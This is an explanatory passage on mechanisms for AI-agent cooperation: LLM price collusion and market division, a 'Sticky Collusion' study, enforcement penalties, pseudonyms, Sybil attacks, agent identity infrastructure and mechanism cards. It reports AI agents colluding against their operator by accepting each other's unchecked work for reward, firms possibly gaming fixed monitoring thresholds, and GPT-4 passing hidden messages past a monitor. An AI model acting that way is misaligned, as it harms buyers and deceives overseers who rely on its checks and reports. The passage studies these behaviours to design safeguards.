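Language models can arrive at collusive prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war. The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the same way under grim trigger. A regulator that searched prompts for instructions to collude could therefore find none, even when prices were above the competitive level.

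Models can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models ran two firms that sold two goods and chose how much of each to make, with larger quantities lowering the price. They could see past results but couldn't send messages. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report in *Institutional AI* that when one firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed, each firm took over the market for its cheaper good in all ten runs.

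It is less clear whether dividing the market hurt buyers. Each good's price was 100 minus half the total quantity. At those costs, two firms competing in the usual way would sell each good at about 63, and a monopolist with the lower cost would charge 70. But the models often produced more than a monopolist would, settling on allocations of about 80 to 5. If those figures are units, the price was about 57.5, lower than under competition. Although dividing a market resembles collusion, it harms buyers only if the firms also restrict output.

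### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Removing the reward for collusion may not end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with agents that check each other's work. In each episode, two agents look for bugs in separate pieces of code and then accept or reject each other's findings. The rules let an agent accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but that log never fits in the messages they can send, so they should always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points for a verdict that matches whether its partner's work was correct, so accepting usually earns more points. Such collusion harms the operator, who relies on checks that nobody has made.

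Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved each pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
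| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour and the agents' memories kept it going. Replacing one agent ended the collusion only if the reward had also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent kept accepting unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. The penalty was weak because it only cancelled the 10 points for accepting correct work, so a larger one might have deterred more collusion.

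Once Cahyono removed the message limit so that complete logs could get through, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests a less sinister explanation of the results, that the agents had adapted to a rule they couldn't satisfy and stopped once they could. Price-fixing has no such easy remedy, because the profit itself causes it. Cahyono also tried two market games, but they couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from ordinary play because new agents had no competitive habit to return to. Cahyono cites a 2022 study in which Q-learning pricing algorithms stopped colluding when they met a new rival.

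### Public rules with rising penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether enforcement can stop firms from dividing a market. They used the two-good market described above, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against each other. One group of firms had no rules, and a second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. For a third, software monitored quantities and market shares for signs of collusion and applied a published series of penalties.

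The series began with a warning. Fines then rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and 100%, and a firm that persisted could be suspended from the market. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. The design rests on the condition

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability of a penalty and S is the expected loss from it. The two sellers above each gain 1 point per round by colluding. A 35% fine would take 1.75 of their 5 points, so it would deter them if they expected to pay it in at least 57% of rounds.

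| Result over 90 runs each | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for every pairing of models. Pairs of models from rival companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

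Almost a quarter of the runs with penalties still showed strong or severe collusion, and none was rated level 0, meaning no sign of collusion. The software imposed 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone rarely deterred firms.

The measured improvement may also overstate the benefit to buyers. The collusion level depends on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated each good's market is, and the software penalised those same patterns. Firms could therefore reduce the measured collusion by spreading production more evenly, without lowering prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. If each firm can make one good more cheaply than its rival, penalising specialisation can even move production to the firm with higher costs.

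### Can a mechanism support only beneficial cooperation?

We can't distinguish a cartel from a useful agreement by the sellers' earnings alone. In the four-buyer example, suppose careful work costs a seller 1 point per job and raises the job's value to the buyer by 2. Buyers can't tell beforehand which seller is careful, so neither seller can charge more by working carefully alone. If both agree to work carefully and charge 3.5, the buyers and sellers all gain.

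| Agreement | Price | Each seller | All buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Cartel | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Careful work | 3.5 | 5 | 12 | 22 |

Both agreements raise the price and increase each seller's earnings from 4 to 5. A mechanism that responds only to the sellers' payoffs can't support one and block the other. A ban on joint price rises would block both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Idowu and colleagues, who call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the *boundary problem*.

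One remedy is to make the buyers parties to any agreement among the sellers. They would sign the agreement on careful work but refuse the cartel, which is no longer an outcome that every player prefers once the buyers count as players. This suits a market with a few known buyers, but it is much harder when there are too many buyers to consult or when the harm falls on people who never deal with the sellers.

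A mediator could instead count the buyers' gains along with the sellers'. It would then choose careful work if that were possible. If it could only choose between prices of 2 and 5, it would charge 2, and the sellers would earn nothing extra by delegating to it. Sellers therefore may not delegate to a mediator that protects outsiders when that protection means giving up profit.

The platform could also enforce contracts about the quality of an agent's own work but not contracts about what rivals charge. A cartel then couldn't rely on contracts or mediators, but it could still use retaliation, which requires only that rivals keep meeting and can see each other's prices. Monitoring messages wouldn't fully solve this either. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, and sellers that watch each other's prices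 may not need messages.

Tewolde argues that evaluations should identify who benefits and who is harmed, and lists as an open question whether mechanisms can support beneficial cooperation without helping agents collude. Researchers could test this with pairs of games that have identical payoffs for the agents but opposite effects on outsiders, like the cartel and the careful-work agreement. A mechanism would pass if agents cooperated often in the game that helps outsiders and rarely in the one that harms them.

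## What must a platform provide, and how should a mechanism be documented?

A marketplace that enforces contracts about the quality of work must be able to check the work and collect the payments. The table lists what each mechanism needs before A and B can rely on it in their swap.

| Mechanism | Lasting identity | Verifiable record of actions | Binding commitment | Transferable payment | Trusted third party | Access to code or behaviour |
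|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yes, to the partner | Each partner's own memory | No | No | No | No |
| Reputation | Yes, to everyone | Yes, shared | No | No | To keep the record | No |
| Mediation | No | Only of who delegated | Yes | No | To act for the agents | The mediator's plan |
| Contracts | Until payment | Of the agreed actions | Yes | Yes | To judge and collect | No |
| Platform fines | Until payment | Of the punishable actions | By the platform | No | To judge and collect | No |
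| Reading or running code | No | No | Yes | No | To confirm which code runs | Yes, code |
| Similarity | No | No | No | No | To supply the score | Yes, behaviour |

Lasting identity matters when punishment comes after the swap. Repetition requires only B to recognise A, but reputation requires every future partner to. A contract or fine requires the agent to stay within reach until it has paid, though a deposit can remove that requirement. The other three mechanisms settle everything within one swap, so A could take part under a name it never uses again.

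Repetition, reputation, contracts and fines all fail if nobody can tell careful work from hasty work. A mediator avoids this problem because it controls the work and only has to identify which agents delegated to it. Programs and similarity scores give an agent its evidence before anyone acts.

The required commitment differs from row to row. An agent that delegates must be unable to take back control, an agent that signs a contract must be unable to back out, and the program an owner submits must be the one that acts. Fines apply to agents without their consent, but the platform must commit to collecting them. Repetition requires no commitments, which Tewolde and colleagues count as an advantage. Similarity also requires none, because it works only on agents that treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's.

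Contracts are the only mechanism that must transfer value from one agent to another, while a fine only has to take value away. Repetition is the only mechanism A and B could run without help. Agents can spread reputations by gossip, but a shared record needs someone to maintain it.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

Identity is the hardest requirement to meet, because software can register under a new name in seconds. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this harms a community. Their game is the running example with every payoff lowered by 1. This doesn't affect anyone's incentives, so the numbers below are from the running example.

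A large population plays in random pairs, and everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and cooperation is stable for α up to 1/2. If players can change names at will, A can defect, collect its extra point and return under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with it as a newcomer.

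Players could threaten to permanently stop cooperating if anyone defects. That threat sustains cooperation only until the first mistake, which happens almost immediately in a large population.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative makes newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q. A public random signal sets when dues are payable, so observers can tell them from cheating. In a large population with few mistakes, a newcomer expects 2 − 2(1 − α)q points in its first round and a veteran expects 2 + αq. A veteran that cheats gains 1 point now and, if it stays, starts the next round as a newcomer. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

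(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a fifth of the players leave after each round, q must be about 0.69. A newcomer then expects 0.89 points in its first round, less than it would get from mutual defection, while a veteran expects 2.14. The average across all players is 1.89 instead of 2. Newcomers bear this loss although they have done nothing wrong. eBay sellers imposed a mild form of dues on new buyers by waiting for their cheques to clear before shipping, while they shipped to established buyers immediately.

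Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in large populations where mistakes are rare but never disappear. Under any rule, veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that starting over as a newcomer is unattractive. Letting veterans exploit newcomers creates that gap with the smallest total loss, because the veteran gains 1 of the 2 points that the newcomer loses. Schemes that start newcomers on small jobs waste more, since nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

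### Entry fees and permanent names

A platform could charge for each name instead. With α at 0.2, a fee worth 1.25 points is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat gains 1 point and has to pay the fee again with probability 0.8. If the platform shares the fees among existing players, the average player gets its money back. But players who plan a short stay lose money, and others may stay only to collect a share of the fees.

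If the platform keeps the fees, they shut some users out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round and poor players value money 100 times as much as wealthy ones. A fee high enough to deter the wealthy would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points. Over an expected ten rounds, mutual cooperation earns that player only 10 points more than mutual defection. Companies that run agents also differ greatly in wealth, so a single fee could shut some of them out of a marketplace.

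Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary checks each player's identity and issues them one permanent name per marketplace. Players cooperate with holders of these names and defect against everyone else, so a player who chooses a permanent name commits to keeping their record. Newcomers then don't have to put up with defection before others cooperate with them, and cooperation fails only after mistakes.

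The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to which player. With a *blind signature*, it certifies a name without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It could still guess who owns a name by watching which new one appears just after a request, so players should wait a random time before using their new names.

### One owner with many names

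An agent can also fake a good record. If the marketplace lets agents choose their partners, A can register two names and report a careful swap between them. Both names then become veterans without first accepting the worse treatment given to newcomers. Friedman and Resnick's model largely excludes this because it pairs players at random, and two names with the same owner would rarely meet in a large population.

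Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call such schemes *Sybil attacks*, in which someone creates many fake identities to undermine a network. They cite a fraud that used fake accounts to stream computer-generated music and took millions of dollars from Spotify. Sybil attacks can also affect mechanisms that don't depend on reputation. For example, Tewolde and colleagues let players vote on mediators and contracts, so an owner with several agents in the group could outvote the others.

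A platform can make fake identities more expensive by charging for names, or prevent them by issuing one name per owner. Software agents' names have to belong to their owners, because a company can start a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one. Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour, not as a measure of skill. Reputation can motivate good behaviour only if its loss affects whoever decides how the agent behaves. An owner that can cheaply register new companies can still get new names.

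### What agent infrastructure would do

Chan and colleagues use *agent infrastructure* to mean shared systems outside the agents that shape how they interact, as traffic lights do for drivers. One such system, *identity binding*, confirms the identity of a person or company and then links an agent or its actions to that identity. An intermediary can keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone has a good reason to ask.

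This differs from a blind signature, where the issuer can't reveal the owner. A blind signature is enough for reputation, which only requires the name to last. But if B's agent breaks a contract and owes more than its deposit, A needs to know whom to sue. A platform therefore has to choose its mechanism before deciding how much anonymity to allow.

An *agent ID* would identify one running copy of an agent and carry any certificates about it, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. Certificates are only as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than websites without one.

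They also propose *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions. Two owners could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. This would limit the harm from a bad contract, but it could also make owners supervise their agents less carefully. A rollback wouldn't help with a translation that B has already read and used.

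### What agents can use so far

Existing protocols are better at identifying which software is calling than at showing how it has behaved. According to *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, standards bodies mostly treat agents as running software, not as users. Under the SPIFFE standard, an agent carries a cryptographic document with an identifier made up of a trust domain, such as a company's network, and a path within it. A newer scheme, AIMS, binds the agent's credential to its owner's and leaves a trail back to a person or organisation.

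The survey points to two protocols for communication, A2A between agents and MCP between agents and tools, with the OAuth 2.1 standard controlling access. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token applies to a single service. It can't link an agent's behaviour towards different partners, or link helper agents to the agent that created them. So an agent could treat a partner badly on one service and join another that has no record of it.

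These standards therefore supply part of a lasting identity. An organisation that runs its own trust domain can create as many identifiers as it likes, so partners would have to keep their records under the owner's name. A verified name also doesn't show whether a contract review was careful, so the marketplace would still have to inspect the work.

Agents can pay each other, as they do on the OKX marketplace. *Smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that release money when a condition is met, can make a payment binding, and Chan and colleagues think agents can use them with little change. But a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for anything that happens outside the blockchain. It could hold A's and B's deposits, for example, but someone would have to report whose work was hasty.

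Prototypes provide more access to code than systems in common use. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that an ordinary cryptographic key doesn't prove who operates an agent or that its code is unchanged. Its prototype checks the operator's biometric data and produces a mathematical proof of which program ran. Because it treats the program as the identity, an update would create a new identity, and reputation would have to be attached to the operator instead.

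Trusted hardware is another option. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protected processing on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slowed language models by no more than 7%. They also describe how such hardware can process private information and then verifiably delete it. A and B might use this to let a checker inspect their prompts without revealing them to each other. But the *AI Identity* survey notes that an agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, so knowing which model is running wouldn't give a program like FairBot the proof it needs.

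### A card for each mechanism

AI companies often publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, how they tested it and its limitations. Tewolde proposes a similar *mechanism card*, which would list the infrastructure a mechanism requires, its formal model and guarantees, the implementation researchers tested, its measured performance and any safety failures they observed. Tewolde proposes this because designers in different fields control different parts of an interaction, so there may be no mechanism that is best everywhere.

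A short card for the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested in CoopEval might look like this. The last row is not part of their proposal.

| Field | Contracts in CoopEval |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Points that players can transfer; actions that software observes without error; automatic payment; a vote on proposals |
| Formal guarantee | Some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the payoffs of any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the base game; universal defection also remains an equilibrium |
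| Implementation | Each player proposes a payment for each action; the proposal with most approvals wins; it binds only if all players accept |
| Test | Six language models told to maximise their own points; four dilemmas with two or three players; three repeats |
| Performance | Average score 0.801 ± 0.037, compared with 0.072 ± 0.015 without a mechanism |
| Observed failures | Most models often wrote inadequate contracts for the Trust Game; Claude scored only 0.557; GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing in the Stag Hunt |
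| Not tested | Misjudged work, unpaid debts, hostile agents, harm to outsiders |

The guarantee holds only if agents have savings or leave a deposit. In the contract that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proof, every player that does its part collects M points from each of the others, where M is larger than any difference between two of a player's payoffs. In the running example M could be 4, so a lone defector would earn 3 points and owe 4. A smaller payment would also work in this game, but a designer who relied on the general theorem wouldn't know that.

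### What a designer could decide with one

Suppose the operator of A and B's marketplace has cards for contracts and mediation. Contracts have the higher score, but they require software that observes each action without error, and hasty work looks fine on delivery. Without a good inspector, the operator would do better to choose the mediator, which controls how much computing each job gets. The row on failures would help the operator decide whether to let agents write their own contracts. If many customers use weaker models, the operator could offer a few tested templates instead.

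The performance row is less useful on its own. A score depends on the test setup, so the operator can't compare scores from different studies. Cards would need a shared set of tests, which researchers would have to repeat as new models appear. Independent testers should run them, since a company selling a mechanism could pick games in which the mechanism does well. TrustARC's certificates show that unchecked claims can be unreliable.

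The row for untested conditions matters because a short list of failures can mean either that a mechanism is safe or that nobody tested for other failures. For example, CoopEval's contracts had no failures involving disputes over quality because its software recorded every action correctly.

A card should also describe one version of a mechanism rather than a whole family, because versions differ in their guarantees and performance. In Wyse and colleagues' tests, for example, contracts that listed squares raised the average score, but contracts written in words didn't.

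A single card headed "contracts" would hide these differences, and an operator could adopt the version in words because of results for the version with squares. To support a claim about contracts in general, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, such as who proposes the terms or how software enforces them, and find that the result still holds.
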